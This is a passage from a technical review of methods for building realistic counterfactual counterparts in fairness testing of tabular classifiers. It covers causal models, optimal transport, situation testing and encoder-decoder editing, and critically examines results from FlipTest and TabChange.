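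Other recent work still aims mainly to find more discriminatory instances. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GRFT, a generator that uses a genetic algorithm followed by a random local search. On models already repaired for fairness, GRFT found about three times as many instances as EIDIG in 1% of the time. Like ADF, it relies on clipping to keep its records realistic.

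Monjezi and colleagues use generative models more sparingly in their work on worst-case discrimination, adding generated records to the real ones only when a group has too few for a reliable estimate. For a heart-disease dataset of about 300 patients, they added 1,000 generated records for each sex. They tried CTGAN and TVAE, a companion model from Xu and colleagues that learns to compress records into codes and reconstruct them.

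Which of the two works better depends on the dataset. One of their scores is higher when generated records are harder for a simple classifier to distinguish from real ones.

| Dataset | CTGAN | TVAE | Uniform random drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| German Credit | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| MEPS (2015 version) | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Student performance | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

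CTGAN did almost as badly as random sampling on this version of MEPS, which has 137 features. LIMI's version has 40, so the result does not apply to it directly, but a tester whose data has many features should check the generator before relying on it.

CTGAN can also distort the relationships that matter most for fairness. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) compared it with much simpler statistical models on the Adult dataset. They measured how far the joint distribution of race and income in the generated data differed from the real one, where zero means no difference. CTGAN scored 0.132, the simpler models scored 0.002, and a baseline that treats all columns as unrelated scored 0.005. CTGAN ran on its default settings and might have done better with tuning, but the result shows that a generator can produce believable individuals and still misrepresent how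 income differs between racial groups.

Their own method addresses a different practical problem, a bank that has no record of its customers' race. The bank's data might contain savings, occupation and loan outcome, while a census contains occupation and race. The simplest version draws an occupation, then draws savings and loan outcome from the bank's customers in that occupation, and race from the census for the same occupation:

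p(outcome, savings, occupation, race) = p(occupation) × p(outcome, savings | occupation) × p(race | occupation).

This assumes that race has no further connection with savings or loan outcomes among people in the same occupation. If Black and white teachers have different savings, the generated data will not contain that difference, so a test will miss any discrimination that works through it. Ramineni and colleagues found that fairness measures on their generated data were close to those on real data, but they measured group fairness and did not build flipped pairs.

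Newer generative models reproduce relations between columns more accurately. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, are now strong competitors to CTGAN. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) reports an average error of 0.034 in the correlations between pairs of columns, compared with 0.041 for TabSyn, an earlier diffusion model. However, its model is designed to produce fairer data, and the gain in fairness lowers AUC by about 15 points compared with the strongest alternatives. A tester needs data that preserve the population's inequalities, because a model may discriminate through them. A generator that reduces those inequalities could make the tested model look fairer than it is.

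## Building the counterpart with causal models, optimal transport and matching

LIMI is designed to produce a realistic base instance, then creates the counterpart by changing a single entry. For both people to be realistic, the tester also has to decide what else would differ about the second. A causal model calculates those differences from equations. Optimal transport pairs members of one group with members of the other to minimize the total difference between pairs. Matching searches for real people who resemble each member of the pair.

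### Causal models: three steps

A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation determines the feature from its direct causes and from an unobserved factor U that is specific to the individual:

X_j = f_j(direct causes of X_j, U_j).

The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect and must not contain loops. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an intervention as replacing one feature's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

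Suppose an employer hires only people who are at least 175 cm tall, and a woman who is 170 cm tall and weighs 60 kg applies. In a made-up model, M is 1 for men and 0 for women, and

height = 165 + 13 × M + U

weight = height − 100 + V.

The tester builds her counterpart in three steps:

1. Infer her unobserved factors. She is 5 cm taller than the average woman, so U = 5. Her weight gives V = 60 − 70 = −10.
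2. Change the attribute by setting M to 1.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Her height becomes 165 + 13 + 5 = 183 cm, and her weight becomes 183 − 100 − 10 = 73 kg.

| | Sex | Height | Compared with the average for that sex | Weight | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | female | 170 cm | 5 cm taller | 60 kg | no |
| Plain flip | male | 170 cm | 8 cm shorter | 60 kg | no |
| Causal counterpart | male | 183 cm | 5 cm taller | 73 kg | yes |

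Flipping only sex turns a fairly tall woman into a short man and reveals no discrimination. Her causal counterpart is a fairly tall man, whom the employer hires, which reveals the discrimination. Weight also has to be recalculated after height. If the tester updated only height, the result would be an underweight man of 183 cm and 60 kg.

The second step is trivial, so the result depends on the equations and on the assumption that U stays the same. If women's heights have a standard deviation of 6 cm and men's 7.2 cm, someone could argue that the applicant should instead keep her position relative to others of the same sex, which would make her 184 cm tall as a man. No dataset can settle this, because nobody appears in one as both a woman and a man.

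Alvarez and Ruggieri use the same steps for the bank's loan applicant in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. In their simulated data, being a woman lowers a person's salary by 15,000 on average, and lowers the account balance by 1,200 plus 30% of the lost salary. The woman with a salary of 35,000 therefore becomes a man with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. (The paper prints her own balance as both 7,048 and 7,948, and the higher figure fits the equations better.)

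The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000. Her counterpart scores only 120,056, so the bank would refuse him as well. Her sex lowered her salary and balance but did not change the bank's decision. It did change the decision for 376 of the 1,712 simulated women (22%). The bank refused them but would have accepted their counterparts.

These equations add the unobserved factor U as a final term, so subtraction recovers it exactly. When the equations don't allow exact recovery, the tester gets a range of possible values for U and therefore a range of counterparts. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both approaches and found no difference in their results. They also assume that no hidden factor affects several features at once, an assumption they describe as difficult to test.

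### Updating features by rule

*Fairness Invariants* updates the dependent features with rules instead of fitted equations. One test case for its tool, Remi, is a small hiring program. In this program, belonging to a certain ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank, where a lower rank is better. The program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5.

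An applicant from outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college rank of 17 scores −4, so the program hires them. Their counterpart's college has rank 22, which lowers the score to −9, so the program rejects the counterpart. Changing only the applicant's ethnicity would have missed this difference, because the hiring rule doesn't use ethnicity. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 whose counterpart got a different decision.

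Remi then trains a decision tree to describe where such pairs occur. One of its rules for the hiring program covers college ranks from 14.6 to 17.25 combined with 12 to 14.8 years of experience, and accounts for 301 of the 2,250 cases. The program can refer applicants in these regions to a human. Doing so left only two discriminatory cases, but it also referred 2,670 applicants whose pairs had received equal treatment.

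The counterparts in this example are exactly right because the program that generates the applicants contains the rule, but no such program exists for real applicants. For neural networks trained on the Adult dataset, Remi changes "Husband" to "Wife", but *Fairness Invariants* acknowledges that other dependencies may be unknown and that some of its counterparts may be invalid. It also takes its discriminatory instances for these networks from Themis, ExpGA and LIMI, which look for people whose outcome changes after a plain flip of the protected attribute. The search can therefore miss people whom the model disadvantages only through related features.

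### Choosing which features may change

Even with a correct model, somebody has to decide which features should change along with sex. Chockler and Halpern leave this decision to a regulator. A bank can ask the regulator to make salary an "allowed" variable, which the test then holds fixed, but the bank has to show a business need.

Two toy systems show how much depends on the regulator's choice. In both, women have low salaries and men have high ones. In the second, women are also less impulsive than men.

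| The bank approves a loan if | Salary changes with sex | Salary stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| the loan is small or the salary is high | unfair | fair |
| the salary is high or impulsivity is low | fair | unfair |

In the first row, the bank refuses a woman who asks for a large loan, and her counterpart gets the loan only because his salary is higher. In the second row, the bank approves everybody in this toy world. But if the tester holds a woman's salary fixed, her counterpart is an impulsive man with a low salary, whom the bank would refuse. No such man exists there, since every man has a high salary. Allowing a variable can thus bring back the kind of unrealistic person that the causal model was supposed to remove.

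### When the graph is wrong or disputed

If a causal model is missing the arrow from the sensitive attribute to a feature, changing the attribute leaves that feature as it was, just as a plain flip would. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that works out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. The bank's system treats the holidays as a separate input, so changing the applicant's religion doesn't change them. Chockler and Halpern suggest checking whether the inputs reveal anything about the sensitive attribute, individually and in combination. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but correlate with salary only among men. It would then reveal nothing about sex by itself, but would reveal something when combined with salary.

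An arrow can also point the wrong way. Race and native country are correlated in the Adult dataset. If race affects country, a tester who changes race has to change country too. If country affects race, or ancestry affects both, the tester should leave country alone. The correlation fits all three graphs equally well, so the tester needs information from outside the data to choose between them. Graphs learned automatically can also contain wrong arrows. In CausalFT's graph for Adult, for example, age affects sex.

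One response is to try several graphs. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* does this to test general advice about building fair models, such as whether to include sensitive features in training. Its tool starts from a dataset on which a piece of advice works, searches through equivalent causal graphs, generates new datasets from them and checks whether the advice still works. A tester could likewise build a counterpart under each plausible graph and rely on the verdict only if it is the same under all of them. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a single graph for each dataset and leave competing graphs to future work.

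### Optimal transport: FlipTest

*FlipTest* needs no causal graph. Suppose three women have 1, 3 and 6 years of work experience, and three men have 2, 5 and 9. The method pairs each woman with a different man so that the sum of the squared differences in experience is as small as possible.

| Pairing of women with men | Squared differences | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 5, 6 with 9 | 1 + 4 + 9 | 14 |
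| 1 with 5, 3 with 2, 6 with 9 | 16 + 1 + 9 | 26 |

The optimal pairing preserves everyone's rank, as it always does with one feature and this cost function. If heights are normally distributed with the standard deviations given earlier, the 170 cm woman's counterpart is 184 cm tall.

With several features, there is no single ranking to preserve, so the pairing depends on the cost function, for example on how many centimetres of hair count as much as a year of experience. Dwork and colleagues faced the same difficulty in measuring how similar two people are.

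Now suppose an employer hires anyone with at least five years of experience. It rejects the woman with three years but hires her counterpart, who has five. She therefore belongs to the flip set, the people whose outcome differs from their counterpart's. If h is 1 for people the employer hires and 0 for the rest, and G(x) is the counterpart of woman x, the flip set has two parts:

F⁺ = women with h(x) > h(G(x)), who do better than their counterparts

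F⁻ = women with h(x) < h(G(x)), who do worse.

For an exact pairing, the size of F⁺ minus the size of F⁻ equals the number of women hired minus the number of men hired. In the example, both differences are −1. If F⁺ and F⁻ are the same size, the employer hires men and women at the same rate. But if both are large, the employer may still be favouring some women and disadvantaging others, which a comparison of hiring rates would not show.

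*FlipTest* also produces a transparency report, which ranks features by how much, and how consistently, people in the flip set differ from their counterparts. For the woman in the example, it would list two fewer years of experience. This difference may explain the decision but doesn't prove the cause, since the model might be using another feature correlated with experience.

Finding the exact pairing takes too long for large datasets, and the result can change drastically with a new sample. *FlipTest* therefore trains a generative adversarial network to turn a woman's record into a man's. The generator G minimises the average of

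D(G(x)) + λ·c(x, G(x)),

where D is higher for records that look artificial, c is the cost of the change and λ sets the balance between the two. An exact pairing gives each woman a real man as her counterpart. The network gives her a generated one, who may not be feasible.

### What FlipTest found

The main experiments covered a policing model, a hiring model and a model of law school grades.

| Model | People and their counterparts | Did better than counterpart | Did worse than counterpart |
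|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of involvement in a shooting, Chicago | Black people, with white counterparts | 4 | 1,290 |
| Hiring, simulated applicants | women, with male counterparts | 1,215 | 715 |
| Top half of the law school class | Black applicants, with white counterparts | 0 | 835 |

The researchers had deliberately biased the Chicago model by making it rely on past arrests for drug offences. Those arrests were at the top of the transparency report, so the method detected this bias.

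The imbalance of that flip set is more notable than its size. The researchers also mapped a group onto an identical group, so that any flips were noise. The two parts of the resulting flip set held 167 and 148 people, which they put at about 3% of the data each. The 1,290 people are also about 3% of the Black people in the Chicago data. However, the noise test used a deliberately erratic model, and its flips were nearly balanced, while almost all the Chicago flips went one way.

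The method can reveal unfairness that a comparison of hiring rates would miss. The hiring model hired similar shares of women (30%) and men (27%), but the women who did worse than their counterparts tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model was using hair length as a stand-in for sex, which equalised the rates at the expense of short-haired women.

These figures also show an error in the generated counterparts. The two parts of the flip set differ by 500 of the 10,000 women, or five percentage points, while the real hiring rates differ by about three. So the model must have hired the generated men slightly less often than real men.

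*FlipTest* repeats its test of the law school model with counterparts from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues. The flip set then contained 811 people, compared with 835 under optimal transport, and the paper calls the two methods' results nearly identical. The agreement is encouraging, but flip sets of similar size need not contain the same people. The optimal transport flip set tended to contain applicants with higher grades and test scores. The law school model also used race directly, which could account for many of the flips under either method.

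### When group differences have other causes

Optimal transport reproduces every difference between the groups, whatever its cause. One Chicago test compared only people whose true risk was high. The white people in this group were all quite young, while the Black people varied more in age. The mapping therefore gave some older Black people younger white counterparts, although being white would not have made them younger. The model rated these counterparts as riskier.

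The Adult dataset would cause a similar problem. About 60% of the men in it are husbands, but only about 15% of the women are wives. A mapping that reproduces the male group would have to turn at least 45% of the women, none of them wives, into husbands. The gap comes from whom the file includes. Being male did not make these men more likely to marry, since each "Husband" has a wife, whether or not she is in the file. A causal model with an arrow from sex to marital status would make the same mistake if it were fitted to this file.

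The opposite mistake is to assume that discrimination played no part in a group difference. A gap in work experience or prior arrests may be a product of discrimination. We can't determine this from the mapping, because it contains no information about causes.

### Matching: counterfactual situation testing

Situation testing, which began as a legal tool, compares a person who complains of discrimination with similar people from both groups. In the standard version for datasets, if a woman complains that a bank discriminated against her, the tester finds the k women and the k men most similar to her and compares how often the bank refused each group.

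Counterfactual situation testing changes the second group. The tester first builds the complainant's male counterpart with a causal model and then finds the k men most similar to him. If p_c is the share of the women whom the bank refused and p_t the share of the men, the test statistic and its margin of error at the 5% level are

Δp = p_c − p_t

margin = 1.645 × √((p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k).

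Suppose k is 15 and the bank refused 12 of the women and 6 of the men. The difference is 0.40 and the margin is 0.27, so the result is statistically significant. If the bank had refused only 9 of the women, the difference of 0.20 would be smaller than its margin of 0.29.

Both groups consist of real people, so an odd counterpart is not an input to the model. It only determines where the tester looks for comparisons.

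Alvarez and Ruggieri compared the two versions on their simulated loans and on US law school applicants. For the law school data, they made up an admission rule based on grades and test scores, which admitted 505 of 21,790 people.

| Data and attribute | k | Cases, standard version | Cases, counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 15 | 55 | 288 |
| Loans, sex | 250 | 204 | 534 |
| Law school, race | 15 | 33 | 256 |
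| Law school, race | 250 | 78 | 503 |
| Law school, sex | 15 | 77 | 78 |
| Law school, sex | 250 | 484 | 493 |

The extra cases in the loan data come from comparing the women with a different group of men. For women whom only the counterfactual version flagged at k = 15, the bank had refused 92% of similar women and 99% of men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterparts. Those men earned about 11,000 more on average.

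The near tie for sex in the law school data is probably because sex has little effect on grades and scores in the causal model, so each woman's counterpart closely resembles her. At k = 15, the standard version even found more significant cases there, 57 to 43.

The standard version's counts are partly noise, so higher counts are not evidence of greater accuracy. None of these decision rules uses sex or race, so comparing people with exactly the same figures would never find a difference. The standard version finds differences because the nearest men and the nearest women have slightly different figures. On the loan data it flagged 55 women as victims of discrimination and 45 as beneficiaries, which is roughly what random mismatches near the threshold would produce. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead take the 45 as a sign that the standard comparison is unsuitable where women are at a known disadvantage.

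### Too few neighbours

A small k makes the margin of error unreliable. For one woman, the bank had refused all 16 people in her own group and none of the 16 in the other, so the formula gave a margin of zero. Exact methods for small samples would avoid this false certainty.

A large k includes people who are not very similar. With k = 250, the women's group contains about 15% of all the women in the loan data. As k grows further, the test turns into a comparison of refusal rates between all women and all men, which is again a test of group fairness.

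Both experiments matched people on two features. The Adult dataset has about a dozen, so close neighbours would be harder to find. The tester can set a maximum distance, and should then report how many people had too few neighbours within it for a verdict.

Comparing neighbours can also change the verdict on a model that treats a woman and her male counterpart alike. In one case, the bank's rule gave both the same decision, but it had refused half of her neighbours and none of his. She was closer to the threshold than he was. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider this a discriminatory pattern that counterfactual fairness misses. The pattern is better evidence of how the rule treats women in her position than of how it treated her.

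Groups become smaller still when a complaint involves two attributes. Alvarez and Ruggieri tested about 1,830 non-white women in the law school data. At k = 15, they found 8 cases when they required separate evidence of race and sex discrimination, and 130 when they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute. Most of the additional cases had failed the first approach because the separate test for sex found almost no difference. They note that EU law recognises only the approach that requires separate evidence for both attributes, and their result supports legal scholars who consider this inadequate.

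### Whether anyone's sex or race can be changed

Nobody can assign an applicant a different sex or race the way researchers can give or withhold a drug in a trial. It is therefore unclear what "the effect of race" means, or whether there is any fact about what a particular woman would have earned as a man.

One reply is that a fairness test changes a program's input, not the person. Chockler and Halpern treat the bank's neural network as a causal graph whose inputs a regulator can set freely. This fully answers the objection when the test only flips the protected attribute. It does not justify the height of 183 cm or the salary of 50,796, because those are claims about a person.

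Alvarez and Ruggieri reply to critics of counterfactual reasoning that any test for discrimination has to vary the protected attribute somehow, so the question is how. They think these critics overlook one advantage of causal models, which is that they can change everything race has shaped along with race itself.

That answers only part of the objection, because the model still treats race as a separate cause with arrows leading to schooling, neighbourhood and income. If belonging to a race partly consists of such things, race is not a separate cause that can be changed on its own. This criticism applies to adjusting a salary, which relies on an estimated effect, but not to replacing "Husband" with "Wife", which does not.

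Another option is to change only part of the attribute. Sen and Wasow, in a 2016 article that Alvarez and Ruggieri cite, describe race as a "bundle of sticks". Researchers can vary one component at a time, as correspondence studies do with the name on a job application. The resulting claim is about the effect of names, which is narrower than a claim about race but much easier to defend.

Alvarez and Ruggieri consider it enough for the people involved to agree on the causal model. Agreement may be hard in a real dispute, since a bank benefits if the estimated effect of sex on salary is small, and a complainant benefits if it is large. If the two sides can't agree, the tester can still calculate how large the effect would have to be to change the decision. For the woman with a salary of 35,000, even the simulated effect is far too small to change it.

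*FlipTest* avoids the objection by making no causal claim. It looks for patterns in how a model treats two groups, and notes that neither US law on disparate impact nor UK law on indirect discrimination requires a causal link to the protected attribute. Its pairs can therefore justify investigating the model, but they can't show what would have happened to a rejected woman if she had been a man.

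## Editing the sensitive attribute with learned encoders and decoders

Causal models need a graph that people may dispute, and optimal transport copies every difference between two groups into the counterpart, whatever its cause. Another approach trains a neural network to summarise a person's record without the sensitive attribute, then rebuilds the full record from that summary and a different value of the attribute. In practice, the summary tends to keep some information about the original value.

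### Encoding a record and decoding it with a new value

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns a record x and its sensitive attribute a into a short list of numbers, the code z. The decoder turns z and a back into a record. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the record accurately. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution of codes for x, p(z) is a fixed bell curve, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. This term keeps the codes in a region where the decoder has had plenty of training.

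In *On Computing Counterfactuals for Causal Fairness*, Majumdar used a CVAE to build counterparts. The method encodes a Black applicant's record with the value "Black", changes the value to "White", and decodes. These three steps match those for a causal model, with the code standing in for the unobserved factors. The tester doesn't need equations for each feature, but has to assume that the unobserved factors are independent of the sensitive attribute.

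Majumdar tested the method on simulated data, where the true counterpart is known. The table shows the average error when changing race from Black to White.

| Simulated data | Causal model, correct equations | Causal model, linear equations | FlipTest's network | CVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear example | 0.0035 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Law school | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

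The CVAE beat both FlipTest's network and the linear causal model on all three. The results are encouraging, but the causal graphs used in the simulations satisfied the independence assumption, and real data may not satisfy it.

### Traces of the old value

Suppose men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, and the tester wants a female counterpart for a man of 183 cm. A good code would record that he is 5 cm taller than average for his sex, and the decoder would return a woman of 170 cm. But the code could instead record "183 cm". The decoder could then rebuild every training record without using sex, and the counterpart would be a woman of 183 cm, 18 cm above the female average.

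*Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes this failure in networks that edit photographs of faces. Without a further constraint, the decoder ignores the attribute, so changing it has no effect. *Adversarial Information Factorization* (Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues, 2017) also reports unpredictable changes in the output. One likely reason is that, during training, codes with traces of "male" were paired only with the value "male". If the tester pairs such a code with "female", the decoder has not been trained on that combination, and columns unrelated to sex may change.

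The CVAE formula doesn't prevent this, because it compares each record's codes with the bell curve and never compares men's codes with women's. How much information leaks depends on the data. In Majumdar's law school simulation, a predictor that used only the code gave applicants and their true counterparts scores that differed by 0.01 on average, compared with 1.05 for a predictor that used every feature. The code therefore contained almost no information about race. But when Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) trained a similar model on hospital records in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, even a simple classifier could recover some information about patients' ages from the code.

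Louizos and colleagues reduced the leak by penalizing differences between the two groups' distributions of codes. Lample and colleagues instead trained the encoder against a discriminator, a third network that learns to predict the attribute from the code. *DualFair* (2023) used a discriminator the same way and added a cyclic variational autoencoder, which builds a counterpart with a different sensitive value and then flips it back.

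### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from records, offer a way to edit a record without a separate encoder. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, used this ability to turn rough paintings into realistic pictures. Their method adds noise to the input part of the way,

x(t) = x + σ(t) × random noise,

and then removes it step by step. A larger t means more noise. As t increased, the pictures became more realistic but less like the original painting.

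For tabular data, *TabDDPM* (2022) adds Gaussian noise to numerical features and randomly switches the values of categorical ones. To change someone's sex, the tester adds noise to the record, then has the model remove it with sex set to the new value. For the married man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner, a little noise may leave "Husband" in place. Heavy noise will probably remove it but may also erase "cleaner" and the 80 hours, and the model would then return a plausible record of a woman that has little in common with his.

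This is a trade-off between naturalness and proximity, which is how little the counterpart differs from the base instance. A plain flip gives the closest counterpart, but that person may be impossible. A real woman picked at random is a natural counterpart who may be nothing like the cleaner. A tester using a diffusion model sets t to choose a point between these extremes.

According to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a paper on image editing, removing the noise under the new value may not be enough to make the change take effect. Its method uses guidance to strengthen the new value's influence at each step.

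### How TabChange decides whether to flip

*TabChange* presents a tool of the same name that first checks whether the record needs more than a plain flip. It computes the mutual information between the sensitive attribute A and each other feature B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The table shows the result for 50 men and 50 women and a feature that each person either has or lacks.

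| Men with the feature | Women with the feature | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.69 |

If no feature scores above 0.1, TabChange simply flips the sensitive attribute. Otherwise, it trains an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator. If 70% of men and 30% of women have a feature, that feature scores 0.08, so the tool would treat it as only weakly linked to sex. *TabChange* bases the 0.1 threshold on earlier work, including a study of glass-forming materials, rather than on a test of when flips start to produce contradictions.

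The score can also miss strict rules about uncommon values. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and one woman in five is recorded as pregnant. Flipping a pregnant woman's sex always creates a contradiction, but the mutual information between sex and pregnancy is only 0.07.

The opposite error is also possible. Age and job score 0.11 in Bank Marketing, just above the threshold, so TabChange trained the networks there. Race and native country score 0.10 in Adult, so TabChange flipped race without training the networks.

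### Training against a discriminator

When TabChange trains the networks, it uses two losses, which are scores that training tries to lower. The reconstruction loss measures how badly the decoder rebuilds everything except the sensitive attribute:

L_recon = Σ (x′_j − x_j)² + Σ (−ln p_g).

The first sum covers the numerical features, where x_j is the original value of feature j and x′_j is the rebuilt value. The second covers the categorical features, where p_g is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct category of feature g.

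The discriminator loss measures how badly the discriminator predicts the sensitive attribute from the code:

L_dis = average of −α_a × ln r(a | z).

Here r(a | z) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true value a, and α_a is a weight that stops it from scoring well by always predicting the more common value. With a weight of 1, the loss is 0.11 if the discriminator gives the true sex a 90% probability, and 0.69 if it gives 50%.

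The discriminator's training lowers L_dis. The encoder's training lowers L_recon and raises L_dis, which amounts to minimising

L_recon − λ × L_dis,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. TabChange trains mainly on reconstruction for the first few rounds, then increases the adversarial weight gradually up to a limit. Lample and colleagues found a similar schedule critical. In their networks, too large a weight removed so much information that the pictures became blurred, while too small a weight left the edits with little effect.

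A code can still contain information about the sensitive attribute when the discriminator predicts it no better than chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same codes, reached 56.0%. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) explains that a discriminator gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the attribute. Training can lower that bound while the true value stays higher. A tester should therefore train a new classifier on the finished codes. *TabChange* does not report this check.

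### Results on seven datasets

*TabChange* compares its tool with a CVAE and an adapted version of TabDDPM on seven datasets. Four are Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. The other three are ACS Public Coverage (17,850 census records on health insurance), NLSB (4,908 records from US longitudinal surveys) and Simple (an artificial dataset with very strong links between features).

The researchers mined rules from each dataset with FP-Growth and counted the counterparts that satisfied every rule. They measured proximity as the Euclidean distance between each counterpart and its original. Each category has its own column of zeros and ones, so changing one attribute's category flips two columns and gives a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Changing k attributes gives √(2k).

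The main score, the valid counterfactual rate, combines the two measures. It is the share of test records for which a method produces the closest counterpart that satisfies the rules. If methods tie, the record counts for all of them.

TabChange had the highest rate in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute. In five of those eight, it used a plain flip: race on Adult, race and sex on COMPAS, and sex and age on German Credit. No method can produce a counterpart closer to the original input than a plain flip does, so the flip wins whenever its counterpart satisfies the rules. TabChange used its trained networks in the other six tests and had the highest rate in three of them.

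| Dataset and attribute | Distance, CVAE | Distance, diffusion | Distance, TabChange | Valid rate, CVAE | Valid rate, diffusion | Valid rate, TabChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 3.47 | 3.87 | 2.75 | 32.8% | 4.8% | 63.9% |
| NLSB, sex | 4.23 | 5.73 | 3.33 | 28.6% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Simple, sex | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 44.1% |
| Simple, race | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
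| Bank Marketing, age | 5.35 | 2.67 | 6.66 | 11.0% | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| ACS, sex | 2.34 | 3.87 | 4.52 | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

In these six tests, at least 96% of the counterparts from both the CVAE and TabChange satisfied the rules, so the comparison between them depends mostly on distance. Diffusion was less reliable: the share of its counterparts that satisfied the rules ranged from 42% for sex on Simple to 100% on NLSB. The paper describes no guidance for its diffusion model, so a diffusion editor with guidance might do better.

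TabChange's networks were also the slowest to train, taking 23 to 63 minutes, compared with 8 to 36 minutes for the CVAE and under one minute for diffusion. The diffusion time excludes the search for the best noise level. After training, all three methods edit records within seconds.

TabChange's win for sex on Adult is less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Its average distance of 2.75 is equivalent to changing about four categories, and the CVAE's 3.47 is equivalent to changing six. Swapping "Male" with "Female" and "Husband" with "Wife" changes only two. Husbands and wives make up about 45% of the file, and everyone else needs only their sex changed, so this rule would give an average distance of about 1.7. The networks may have changed some other features for good reason, for example because men and women tend to have different occupations, but the paper doesn't separate such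 changes from errors.

For sex on ACS, TabChange's 4.52 is equivalent to changing about ten of the 16 categorical features, while the CVAE's 2.34 is equivalent to fewer than three. The paper does not explain why TabChange did worse. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that if training removes everything correlated with an attribute from the code, the decoder has to reconstruct all of it from the attribute's value alone. This may explain the result, since a man's income, for instance, might then shift towards what is typical for a woman. Alternatively, the decoder may have been bad at rebuilding ACS records.

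When the tests changed two attributes at once, TabChange had the highest valid rate on three of four datasets. The exception was Adult, where diffusion had a valid rate of 45.8% and TabChange 30%, although only 62% of the counterparts that diffusion generated satisfied the rules.

### The German Credit puzzle

On German Credit, 55% of the plain flips for sex and 57% of those for age broke the mined rules, despite mutual information scores of at most 0.04.

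The figure for sex may be a mistake. The paper gives the average distance for this flip as 2, which is the distance for flipping two attributes; flipping one gives 1.41. All the other German Credit results for sex, including those for the CVAE and diffusion, match the results for changing sex and age together. The 55% is therefore probably the result for changing both attributes. The distance for age is the expected 1.41, so the result for age remains unexplained.

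Mutual information between pairs of features can miss relations that involve three or more. Suppose every man in a file has either both a phone and a car or neither, and every woman has exactly one of them. If all four combinations are equally common, neither phone ownership nor car ownership alone has any mutual information with sex, but together they determine it. Every plain flip would then break this rule. Uncommon values, as in the pregnancy example, could add violations that barely affect the score.

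Some of the rules may also hold only by coincidence, which is common in a dataset this small. Even small errors in the rules add up, because a record has to satisfy every rule. If 80 independent rules each wrongly rejected 1% of real people, only 45% would pass.

Mining the rules from the training records and applying them to the 200 unmodified test records would help to distinguish these explanations, but *TabChange* does not report doing this. If only about 45% of the unmodified records passed, the flips would have done little harm, whereas if nearly all passed, the flips would be breaking relations that the mutual information scores had missed.

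The CVAE's results give some reason to doubt the rules. Between 79% and 85% of its German Credit counterparts satisfied them, but these counterparts were at distances of 7.5 to 8.1 from the original applicants and hardly resembled them. Changing all 14 categorical features would give a distance of only 5.3, so the numerical features must have changed a lot too. The CVAE may have satisfied the rules more often by replacing unusual people with typical ones, who are less likely to break a coincidental rule.

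The widely used version of the dataset also has severe errors in its coding information, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. Women who are or have been married share a code with single men, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the column that is supposed to contain it. A rule about "sex" mined from this dataset may actually be about marital status.

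### Why a relative score says little about quality

The valid counterfactual rate measures how often a method beats the others, so it depends on which methods are compared. For sex on ACS, 99.1% of TabChange's counterparts satisfied the rules, but the paper classes 98.5% as invalid, nearly all because another method came closer. Without the CVAE in the comparison, TabChange's rate would have risen from 1.5% to at least 22% with no change to its counterparts, because diffusion's counterparts satisfied the rules for only 76.8% of records.

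Comparing TabChange with a stronger method would lower its rate in the same way. For sex on Adult, the paper does not compare it with the plain flip. If flips break rules only for husbands and wives, the plain flip would win or tie on the other 55% of records, and TabChange's 63.9% would fall sharply. This also suggests it would be better to decide record by record, rather than attribute by attribute, whether a flip is enough.

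The rate also does not measure the size of a win. For race on Simple, TabChange had the smallest average distance of the three methods but only about half the CVAE's rate.

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three tests that don't depend on rivals:

- Composition: "changing" a man's sex to male should return the original record.
- Effectiveness: after a change to female, the result should have the new value.
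- Reversibility: changing the sex to female and back should also return the original record.

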